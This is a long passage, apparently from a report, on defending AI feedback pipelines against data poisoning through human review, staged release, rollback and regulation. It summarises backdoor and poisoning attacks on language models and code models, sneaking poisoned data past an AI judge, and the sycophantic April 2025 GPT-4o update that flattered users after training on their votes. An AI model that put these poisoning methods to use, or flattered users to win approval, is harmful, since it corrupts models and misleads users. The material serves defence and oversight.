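Moderators on social media platforms review 600 to 800 items a day, according to figures cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). At that rate, one person would need 125 to 167 working days to read the 100,200 ratings in the invented example, and the next batch arrives after five hours. Developers therefore have to choose which ratings people will review.

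| What people read | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Small sets with a large effect, such as a golden set | Poison that readers cannot recognise |
| A random sample | Problems that no detector looks for | Most rare attacks |
| Records that a detector flags | Attacks of a kind the detector catches | Everything the detector misses |
| Records that would do the most harm if poisoned | Security code, medical and financial claims, new contributors with a lot of influence | Attacks on subjects that nobody listed |

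Choosing which records to review by their potential harm makes sense for code in particular, because in *LLM Hypnosis* insecure code was the only open-ended task on which a small number of votes had a large effect. This method would miss feedback about the paper's invented animal, which nobody would list as a potential harm.

Developers who read only flagged records never learn what the detector misses, so they should always spend some of their reading time on a random sample. If that sample contains poisoned records that the detector did not flag, the detector needs to be improved.

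### What a reviewer can see

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people can find poisoned data. They built 16 sets of 1,000 small pictures and poisoned 100 pictures in each set, using a different attack for each set. Three annotators inspected each set, for a total of 48 people from three data-labelling companies. They saw each picture with its label and decided whether the picture was clean and correctly labelled.

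| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poison that the annotators caught |
|---|---|---|
| The label | 1 | 92% |
| The picture and the label | 10 | 89% |
| The picture, with a correct label | 5 | Less than 14% |

The annotators also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean pictures. Flagging 9% of all the pictures at random would catch about 9% of the poison, so the professionals did little better than chance on the last kind of attack. They were good at noticing wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat", but often missed slightly altered pixels. The pictures all came from one dataset, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the pictures' resolution may matter.

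As with poisoned images, some poisoned feedback is easier for a reviewer to spot than the rest. A reviewer who knows the subject can catch a thumbs-up on an obviously wrong answer, which resembles a wrong label. False financial news is harder to catch because the reviewer has to look it up. The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* would look odd to most readers unless the attacker disguised them. When a thumbs-up is on a reasonable answer, a reviewer can't tell from the record whether the contributor meant harm.

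The experiments on text are much smaller. For *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), researchers hid one poisoned sentence among 99 ordinary ones from film reviews. Six doctoral students in machine learning who had read the paper carefully searched for anything suspicious with no time limit, and two found the poisoned sentence. The paper rightly draws no conclusion from such a small sample.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), participants found all the poisoned examples from cruder attacks and almost none from the stealthy one. Much of the difference came from their looking for repeated code. One noticed code that seemed familiar from earlier examples, and another used the search function to find more copies of a suspicious snippet, but searching did not work against the stealthy attack. The attack in *SABER* (2024) also took longer to check than older ones. Three graduate students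 spent an average of 21 minutes looking for its poisoned code, compared with about 14 and 10 minutes for two older attacks.

Even expert reviewers may struggle to identify poisoned records. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack on the reference texts that a medical AI consults. A language model rewrote X-ray reports so that, for example, a "massive" finding became "moderate". Two doctoral candidates in medicine looked for the altered reports among 200 texts. Their average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of altered reports they found, was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were altered and 0.09 when two were.

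According to the paper, experts struggle to identify poisoned reports, especially when they are rare. But F1 falls as poisoned reports become rarer, even if the reader's skill stays the same. A reader who catches 60% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones would score 0.48 with 20 poisoned reports and 0.10 with two. The experts may therefore have caught much of the poison while also flagging many clean reports.

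### Preferences have no answer key

A reviewer can't check which of two chatbot answers is better the way they can check a diagnosis against an X-ray. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. Their choices matched the existing labels 56% of the time. The dataset's researchers had agreed with their annotators 63% of the time.

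If a reviewer with that 63% agreement flags every pair whose label they disagree with, they will flag 63% of the labels an attacker flipped and 37% of the rest. If the attacker flipped 0.2% of the labels, only about one flag in 300 will be correct.

The choice of reviewers can also decide the outcome of a review. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators from preference data reversed the majority's judgement of whether the prompt was harmful.

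Asking the original contributor doesn't solve the problem either. On four trials each, Wu's participants chose a response and were then asked to justify the other one, which was labelled as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". If someone with access to the database reversed stored preferences, most annotators would probably confirm the reversed versions, while a hash would expose every change.

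Reviewers can find more problems if they read related records together. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched HH-RLHF for contradictory preferences and identified 3,873 flawed records. Comparison with neighbouring pairs exposed these records, but filters that scored each record alone missed over 99% of them. Most of the contradictions are presumably honest, but the same approach suits detecting attacks spread over many ordinary votes. A review screen should therefore show each rating beside similar ones and beside the contributor's other ratings.

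### How many records to read

Suppose a share *p* of the records is poisoned, and a reviewer recognises a poisoned record with probability *h*, the hit rate. Each randomly chosen record then exposes the attack with probability *hp*, and the chance of finding at least one poisoned record in *n* is

1 − (1 − *hp*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *hp*), which is roughly 3/*hp* when *hp* is small. The table applies this formula to the invented example. The middle row covers the case where 2,000 of the ratings concern medicine, including all 200 of the attacker's.

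| Where the reviewer looks | Poisoned share | Records to read if *h* = 1 | If *h* = 0.92 | If *h* = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 0.2% | 1,500 | 1,630 | 10,700 |
| Medical ratings | 10% | 29 | 32 | 213 |
| The targeted topic | 28.6% | 9 | 10 | 74 |

The last two hit rates come from the experiment by Zeng and colleagues. At the moderators' pace, one person would take 13 to 18 days to read 10,700 records. Narrowing the search helps far more than improving the reviewer, so batch tests should come before reading.

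Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula counts a poisoned record as found as soon as the reviewer flags it. A reviewer who flags 14% of poisoned records and 9% of clean ones would flag about three poisoned records and roughly 975 clean ones among the 10,700, and someone would still have to tell them apart.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer who misses one poisoned record is just as likely to catch the next. Suppose instead that 14% of reviewers recognise the attack whenever they see it and the others never do. One reviewer then has at most a 14% chance of finding it, however many records they read. With twenty reviewers who each see the attack, the chance that at least one recognises it is 95%. For an unfamiliar attack, dividing the sample among several people with different knowledge is therefore better than giving it all to one.

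Finding no poisoned records in a sample is weak evidence that the batch is clean. If *h* is 0.14, a reviewer who reads 1,500 records from the attacked batch has only a 34% chance of flagging a poisoned one.

### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers' hit rates measured when 10% of records are poisoned may not hold when only 0.2% are. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, although they remained about as good at telling targets from other items. Earlier experiments found that rarity alone could raise the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

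The average effect may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of the images, and few went below 1%. Rarity also mattered in a simulated office job with 300 emails, where attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common.

It is less certain whether the rarity of attacks would make feedback reviewers more or less suspicious. In visual search, the shift toward reporting no target was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, probably because the answer was nearly always that nothing was there. In some classification tasks without such information, people instead began to count doubtful cases as targets. Feedback reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. After a quiet month, they might miss a real attack or start to suspect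 harmless users.

A detector's flag can influence reviewers. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that affect searches for rare targets. A reviewer who sees "97% suspicious" next to a record may agree without much thought, and may skim records that have no flag. To reduce this, the developer can mix flagged records with randomly chosen ones and hide the flags until the reviewer has decided. The developer can also measure how much reviewers defer to the detector by giving two groups the same records and showing the flags to only one group.

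### Planted test items

A developer can plant known poisoned records among real feedback to measure each reviewer's hit rate and make poison seem less rare. Airports in many countries do something similar, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. Ju and colleagues used a similar check when they had people label real chatbot conversations. They included one conversation with a known answer in each assignment and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

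Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured how planted targets affected students searching for letters on a screen. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, the students looked for both T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Planting only copies of a known attack may therefore not help reviewers detect a new one.

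The mix of planted items also affects how many real cases reviewers miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where people label images of blood cells. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the planted images, whose answers were known, from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of those in the unlabelled images. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. The platform could then use the known answers to correct for people who consistently gave probabilities that were too low.

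Reviewers have to spend time reading the planted records. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted enough targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. A developer starting with targets in 0.2% of records would have to add about 780 planted records for every 1,000 real ones to reach 44%.

### A second reader

Chen and Howe compared planted targets with the double screening used by a breast cancer service in Australia, where two radiologists read each image independently and a third settles any disagreement. In the experiment, each image in the planted-target condition had only one initial reader, which left time for the planted images. Planted targets led to more hits but also more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that people became better at telling images with targets from images without them. The participants were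 not radiologists, and they searched for letters and blurred discs, so the result is a reason to expect little from planted items but does not prove that double screening is as good.

Evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two searchers reduced the effect of target rarity and another in which it did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, one of which had two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

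The rule for combining reviewers' decisions can matter more than the number of reviewers. Suppose two independent reviewers each catch 14% of poisoned records and wrongly flag 9% of clean ones. If one flag is enough to hold a record, together they catch 26% of poisoned records and hold 17% of clean ones. If both must flag a record, they catch 2% of poisoned records.

A majority vote can miss more poisoned records than a single reviewer. If three independent reviewers each recognise a poisoned record with probability *h*, the chance that at least two of them do is *h*³ + 3*h*²(1 − *h*). Voting therefore raises the hit rate from 92% to 98% when the records are easy to recognise, but lowers it from 14% to 5% when they are hard. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in real judgements. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority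 votes among seven students missed even more. For subtly poisoned records, one reviewer's well-explained suspicion should therefore be enough to hold a topic, even if the others saw nothing.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can read all 100,200 ratings before the next batch arrives, so it is useful for choosing which ones people should read. It is less useful as a second reader, because it may overlook the same things people do. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned pictures with a company's logo blended naturally into the scene. People and GPT-4o each judged whether pictures were suitable for training. Both easily spotted logos that had been pasted on but rarely detected the subtle ones. GPT-4o rejected the subtle pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected originals.

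AI reviewers also have weaknesses. Wu told 15 models, without pressuring them, that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some models relied on rereading their earlier reasoning, and when Wu removed it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When a user openly pushed the models to change a choice, the median model gave in 91% of the time. A contributor's written comment might put similar pressure on an AI reviewer, so it is safer to have the model judge the response before it sees the comment. Draganov and colleagues got poisoned data past an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

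### Where reading helps most

Human review is most useful after something else has narrowed the search. In the targeted topic, even a reviewer with a hit rate of 14% has a 95% chance of flagging a poisoned rating within 74 records. The reviewer can then look for what the ratings have in common instead of judging them one at a time, like the participant who searched for copies of a snippet. Social networks group near-duplicate posts so that reviewers can get through them faster, according to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020). If the attacker used ten versions of the prompt for 200 votes, a reviewer could read one example of each version and then check which accounts sent the rest.

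Reading the records can also uncover faults that don't show up in performance figures. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, yet people found it only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. In Wu's own experiment, swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which suggests why the bug could go unnoticed for so long.

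Even a handful of confirmed cases of poisoning can substantially improve a detector, as Han and colleagues found with images. Confirming that a record is clean is harder, and mistakes can severely weaken a detector. Zeng and colleagues tested one that relies on 100 trusted images. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned data when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. A trusted set should therefore not include ratings just because a reviewer didn't flag them. Ratings made from scratch by trusted annotators are a better source.

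## Human approval and rollback of model updates

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. In the company's explanation, which involves no attacker, users had approved of agreeable answers, and training taught the model to give more of them. Even perfect review of the feedback records would not have prevented this failure, because the feedback was genuine.

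Catching such a failure requires examining the decisions that turn records into a released model. A developer can give a person authority over three of these decisions.

| Decision | What it can catch when every record looks fine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feedback source or changing a reward rule | A reward that favours flattery, or a filter that hides failures | Effects that appear only after training |
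| Releasing a checkpoint | Several harmless changes that combine badly | Behaviour that no tester thinks to try |
| Halting or reversing a release | Problems that appear only with many users or over several days | Harm that users do not notice or report |

### Approving a reward rule

Suppose a reward has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The main part scores accuracy and helpfulness, and the other predicts whether users will give a thumbs-up. A candid answer gets 0.8 on the main part and 0.5 on the other, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up part has weight *w*, the total reward is

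(1 − *w*) × main + *w* × thumbs-up.

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.4*w* is greater than 0.2(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* is more than one third. A weight of 20% is therefore safe in this example. But if another team adds a second signal that favors the flattering answer by the same margin and also has a weight of 20%, the two signals together carry 40% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher, even though each change would have passed a test on its own.

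An approver can find this problem before training starts. The developer scores a few thousand stored pairs of answers under both the old rule and the new one, and somebody reads the pairs whose order changes. If the order changes in 1% of 5,000 pairs, that leaves 50 to read. The check has to cover all the planned changes together, and it can still miss answers that appear later in training and are unlike any in the stored pairs.

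A new source of feedback needs approval too, because it can change who influences the model. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If a model were tailored using feedback from a company with 50 programmers, each would supply about 2% of the feedback, ten times the attacker's share in the invented example.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use than in simulation, because people who are trying to get work done will notice it. This is plausible for code that has to run, but less convincing for conversation, where users may enjoy the behaviour that the developer wants to avoid.

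### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. Each combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of these changes added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal.

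Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company did not publish the weights of the signals, so outsiders cannot work out how much the votes contributed. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' votes and that this reward model was easy for GPT-4o to exploit.

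The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on fixed test sets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some of the internal experts who tried the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it.

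OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers against the experts' doubts and launched the update because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

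The company's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), appeared on 29 April and said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account three days later, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
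- The tests before deployment will include sycophancy.
- Some updates will have an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users try the model and comment on it before launch.
- Release notes will explain known limitations, including for small updates.

The first promise is the most important because it changes what happens when people's judgments conflict with measurements. It does not specify how serious a concern must be or who decides.

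### How much weight to give a tester's doubts

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, citing the lack of sycophancy tests. Lambert is more sympathetic, arguing that engineers naturally trust what they can measure and that so many good scores can make the measurements seem complete. Lambert also rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, and treats the episode as a mistake in training and evaluation.

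The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and training had just rewarded the new model for earning favorable votes. A model that had learned to please voters would do well in the test whether or not its answers were better. A release decision should therefore use at least one measure that was not part of the reward, such as ratings by trained annotators who did not write the prompts. Lambert quotes John Schulman's related suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

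It would be a mistake to conclude that testers' intuition should always win. Their warning was vague, and OpenAI has not said how often similar doubts preceded an update that turned out well. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers express doubts about 80% of harmful updates and 30% of good ones. After such a doubt, the chance that the update is harmful is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27),

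or about 23%. That is too low to cancel the update but much too high to ignore. The sensible response would be to delay the launch while somebody finds out what felt wrong, for example by asking the testers for examples and writing 100 new prompts based on them. OpenAI described its choice as launching or withholding the update. A short delay for a more specific test might have given it the evidence that both options lacked.

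### Staged release and stop conditions

In a staged release, the developer gives a new checkpoint to a small share of users, checks the results and then expands to a larger share. This limits how many people a bad update can reach, though that number may still be large. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a first stage of 1% would have reached about 5 million.

Staging alone would not necessarily have stopped the April update, because the A/B test was already a small release and its results looked good. The developer also needs to decide what would end the release, and to do so before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad number when everything else looks promising. For the assistant in the invented example, the stop conditions could be:

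- a single case in which the model reveals another user's data;
- a fall of more than two percentage points in the share of answers that trained annotators judge accurate;
- a sudden increase in complaints of one kind;
- a tester's specific concern that nobody has yet investigated.

Numerical conditions for stopping a release need to allow for chance. If a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, checking five times as results accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. A stricter threshold for the early checks can bring the total back to 5%, but then only large problems will stop the release early.

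Rare failures can also go undetected in the first stage of a release. If 30,000 conversations produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for sampled records. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have 1,000 failures a day after full release.

Targeted poisoning is even easier to miss. As with a dark launch, a 1% stage in the invented example would include only about five ratings on the attacked topic per cycle, and those could reveal the poisoning only if the users realised that the claim was false.

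Some harms appear too slowly to be caught in a short stage. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A two-day test can measure whether people like an answer, but it is too short to show whether they gradually come to depend on the model's approval.

Long rollout stages conflict with fast retraining. If a stage lasts 24 hours and training produces a checkpoint every five hours, four more candidates will be ready before the stage ends. While 1% of users have the newest checkpoint, only 1% of incoming feedback is on-policy. One compromise is to let automatic tests decide which routine checkpoints go to a small group of users, and to require a person's approval once a day before one goes to all users. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each Composer checkpoint before Cursor deploys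 it.

### Separating builders from approvers

The engineers who design a reward rule know it best, so they should explain it to the approver. They should not approve it themselves, because they have a stake in its success and are likely to test for the problems they already thought of. The same person should not be able to change the rule, edit the tests and approve the resulting checkpoint, because an attacker who stole that person's account could then do all three.

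An approver who sees only the builders' summary is not really independent. The approver needs direct access to the model and the freedom to ask for more tests, and their bonus should not depend on usage figures. Each approval should record the hash of the checkpoint and the exact system prompt that the approver examined. Otherwise somebody could test one version and release another.

Halting a release should require less authority than approving one. If the person on duty stops a good update by mistake, users keep the old version for a few more hours, but waiting for a committee to stop a harmful update could leave it in use overnight. Monitoring software can also be allowed to halt a release. Resuming the release should require an approver who knows why it stopped.

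### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

Changing the system prompt is the quickest repair because it does not change the model's weights. OpenAI used it to reduce sycophancy within hours. It is less suitable for poisoned feedback, since any false claim or backdoor the model has learned remains and may affect its response to any request the prompt does not cover.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since. The developer must have kept that checkpoint in working order, along with its system prompt and the software that runs it, and can use the hash recorded when the checkpoint was made to confirm that nobody has altered it in storage. The old version may lack recent safety fixes or work badly with new features, so it is worth practising a rollback before one is urgent.

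Training has to stop as well, because the poisoned records are still in the database and a pipeline that keeps running may train the restored model on them five hours later. An honest mistake like OpenAI's can cause a similar problem, since users give thumbs-up to a flattering model's answers while it is live, and a later training run can learn from those votes. The developer should therefore set aside all feedback on the withdrawn version until somebody has reviewed it. This requires each record to identify the checkpoint that produced the response.

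### Tracing the effects of tainted data

To choose which model version to restore, the developer needs lineage records showing which data trained each version. Suppose the 200 poisoned votes enter training in cycle 40, and the developer discovers them in cycle 54, about three days later.

| Item | How the votes reached it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 39 | They did not | Restore it |
| Checkpoint 40 | It trained on them | Withdraw it |
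| Checkpoints 41 to 54 | Each started from the one before | Withdraw them |
| Reward model updated in cycle 45 | It trained on votes from the previous five cycles | Restore or retrain it |
| Smaller model that learned from checkpoint 48's answers | It may have copied the false claim | Test it, then retrain it if necessary |

The last two are easy to overlook because neither is a version of the main model. NSA and its partner agencies warn that when bad data compromises one model, it can also compromise any model built on it, and they advise organisations to track the training data behind each line of models. The reward model matters most. If it still gives higher scores to answers that repeat the attacker's claim, training the restored chat model with it can bring the claim back, even if the new data contains no poisoned votes.

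The developer can then repeat the training from checkpoint 39 without the 200 votes. This preserves what the model could learn from about 1.5 million honest ratings over 15 cycles. However, some of those ratings may reinforce the false claim, because from cycle 41 onwards users were rating answers from affected checkpoints and some may have sincerely approved of it. Leaving out the honest ratings on that topic from those 14 cycles would remove about 7,000 records, less than 0.5% of the total.

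Repeating the training does not recreate exactly what would have happened without the attack, because a clean model would have given different answers and users would have rated those. The remaining records are also no longer on-policy. Restoring checkpoint 39 and collecting new feedback may be simpler if it loses only a few days of learning.

### The limits of unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data, without repeating the training. The obvious method is to save the change that each batch makes to the weights, then subtract a bad batch's change later. This does not remove the bad batch's effect on later updates, which started from weights it had already changed.

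Subtracting a poisoned update's weight change fails to undo the poisoning once the model has been trained further. Suppose a model has a single weight, and each cycle moves it halfway from its old value to the value that best fits the new data. In cycle 1, poisoned data shifts the best-fitting value by δ, which moves the weight by δ/2. Each later clean cycle halves the remaining effect, leaving δ/32 after cycle 5. Subtracting the original δ/2 at that point leaves an error of 15δ/32 in the opposite direction, 15 times as large as the error it was meant to remove. In a language model, later training also changes how the weights interact, so no single correction factor would solve the problem.

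Another method trains the model to make the poisoned responses less likely. This can suppress the attacker's exact wording but leave the model making the same claim in other words or languages. Too much of this training can also damage the model's answers on related subjects. Sanderson and colleagues found that a later batch of poisoned data can restore a backdoor that training seemed to have removed.

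It is also hard to confirm that unlearning has worked. The ideal comparison is a model retrained without the poisoned records, but a developer who can train that model doesn't need unlearning. Without that comparison, the developer can question the model about a known false claim in many ways, but can't test for an effect that nobody knows about. Unlearning is therefore a reasonable temporary measure against a known false claim, but a poor choice for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

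Splitting the data among several models that vote, as Ghitu and Wicker do, would reduce the retraining needed for exact removal. If one account cast all 200 poisoned votes and all its ratings went to one of 20 models, the developer would need to retrain only that model. If 20 accounts cast the votes and each account was assigned to a model at random, about 13 of the 20 models would be trained on poisoned votes. If the system assigned each vote separately, almost certainly all 20 would be.

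### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

Regulators face a similar problem with medical software that keeps changing after approval. A December 2022 law allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain, and the FDA issued a revised final version in August 2025.

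A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan should state whether software makes the changes automatically or a person is involved, and how often updates will happen. The agency will consider automatic updates, but suggests limiting what they can change.

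The manufacturer also sets the criteria for success in advance. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer plans to retrain a patient monitor, which sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable, to give fewer false alarms. It commits to keeping the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a fixed margin of the original device's. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. In a second version of the example, the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to add this improvement to the device's approved uses because the plan did not include it.

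The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the version before it. This is a good rule for any model that learns continually. If each checkpoint were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, a model updated every five hours could lose 30 points in just over six days and still pass every test. Comparing each checkpoint with the original, using the same tolerance, would limit the total loss to one point.

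Developers should not have access to test data, and the FDA asks manufacturers what will prevent developers from learning too much about a test set through repeated use. On a five-hour update cycle, they would use it more than 30 times a week. The FDA also asks about controls against malicious addition or deletion of data, and about the criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

The guidance is not binding, and these questions are suggestions. But a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan will generally be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

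### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. If such a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of film recommendations that gradually change what viewers like, which then changes the data the system receives. The requirement would probably also cover a high-risk system that learned from users' votes to flatter them.

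The second requirement is for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It clearly covers break-ins to the feedback database, but it may not cover poisoning through ordinary use, because the same paragraph begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities, and a customer is authorised to vote. The explicit mention of data poisoning suggests that such attacks are covered, but the text does not settle the question. Article 15 also does not require a rollback procedure, although it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust.

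Neither requirement applies yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, which the publication describes as already subject to EU safety law.

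The amendment also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This exemption does not appear to cover the requirement on feedback loops, because that requirement comes under robustness.

Like the FDA, the EU lets developers plan changes in advance. Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. A change in a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the developer specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

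The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA itself reviews a medical device's plan, whereas under Article 43 the developer carries out the assessment without an outside body for most uses in Annex III. A company could therefore decide which of its future updates need no further assessment, so it is more important that the people who approve updates are not the people who build them.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company's older system could learn from feedback every day without a significant design change, so it is unclear whether Article 15 would ever apply to it.

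## Delay and cost of each control

People can approve updates only as fast as they can examine them. The slowest compulsory step limits a feedback pipeline's throughput, which is the number of records it can move from capture to training in a given time. In the invented example, 100,200 ratings arrive every five hours. A program can easily check their signatures in that time, but a person who reads one rating a minute gets through only 300.

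Every control has some mix of four drawbacks: it uses processor time, takes up reviewers' hours, delays feedback from reaching the model, and loses honest records by deleting them or holding them until they are no longer useful. Reducing one often increases another. For example, deleting every flagged rating saves the hours needed to read them, but loses about 5,000 honest ratings per cycle at the 5% false positive rate used earlier.

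### What computers can check cheaply

Integrity checks take very little computing time. A cautious estimate is that one processor core can hash 200 megabytes or make 10,000 signatures per second. If each record is 10 kilobytes, hashing a whole cycle takes about five seconds and signing it takes about ten.

AI judging costs more, but far less than human reading. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues had people and GPT-5.2 label TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. The human labels cost 8.3 cents per comment and the AI labels about 0.1 cents. Judging every rating in the invented example at that AI price would cost about $108 per cycle. But the typical comment had only 14 words. If feedback records needed 20 times as much text, the estimate would rise to more than $2,000.

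Classifiers trained on 24,774 of the AI labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. This is good evidence for using AI to label hostility, which is usually visible in the text, but little evidence that it can detect poisoned votes, which may look normal.

AI judging also adds delay. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a security system that sent 31% of its cases to a language model. This raised the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, or about 21 seconds for each case the model reviewed, and raised the F1 score by only 0.004. At that speed, reviewing 5,000 flags would take 29 hours one at a time, but about 18 minutes with 100 running at once. The 18-minute delay could fit within a five-hour loop, but the small gain in F1 might not justify the cost.

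### Why late feedback is worth less

When a record is held for review, the model it describes is older by the time training uses it. If the loop produces a new checkpoint every five hours, a 24-hour hold makes a rating about five checkpoints older than it would otherwise have been. What users want, or how they use the model, may also have changed by then.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured how a backlog of training data affected a language model learning to solve mathematics problems. The model averaged 41.1% across six tests when trained on fresh data, and 36.3% when finished attempts piled up faster than training could use them.

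*DORA* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary. Answers from a model one version old were as accurate as fresh ones on problems of equal difficulty. Overall, the older answers were right less often (55.6% compared with 58.9%) because hard problems take longer to answer, so more of them finish after an update and count as old. These results do not measure what a model learns from older answers.

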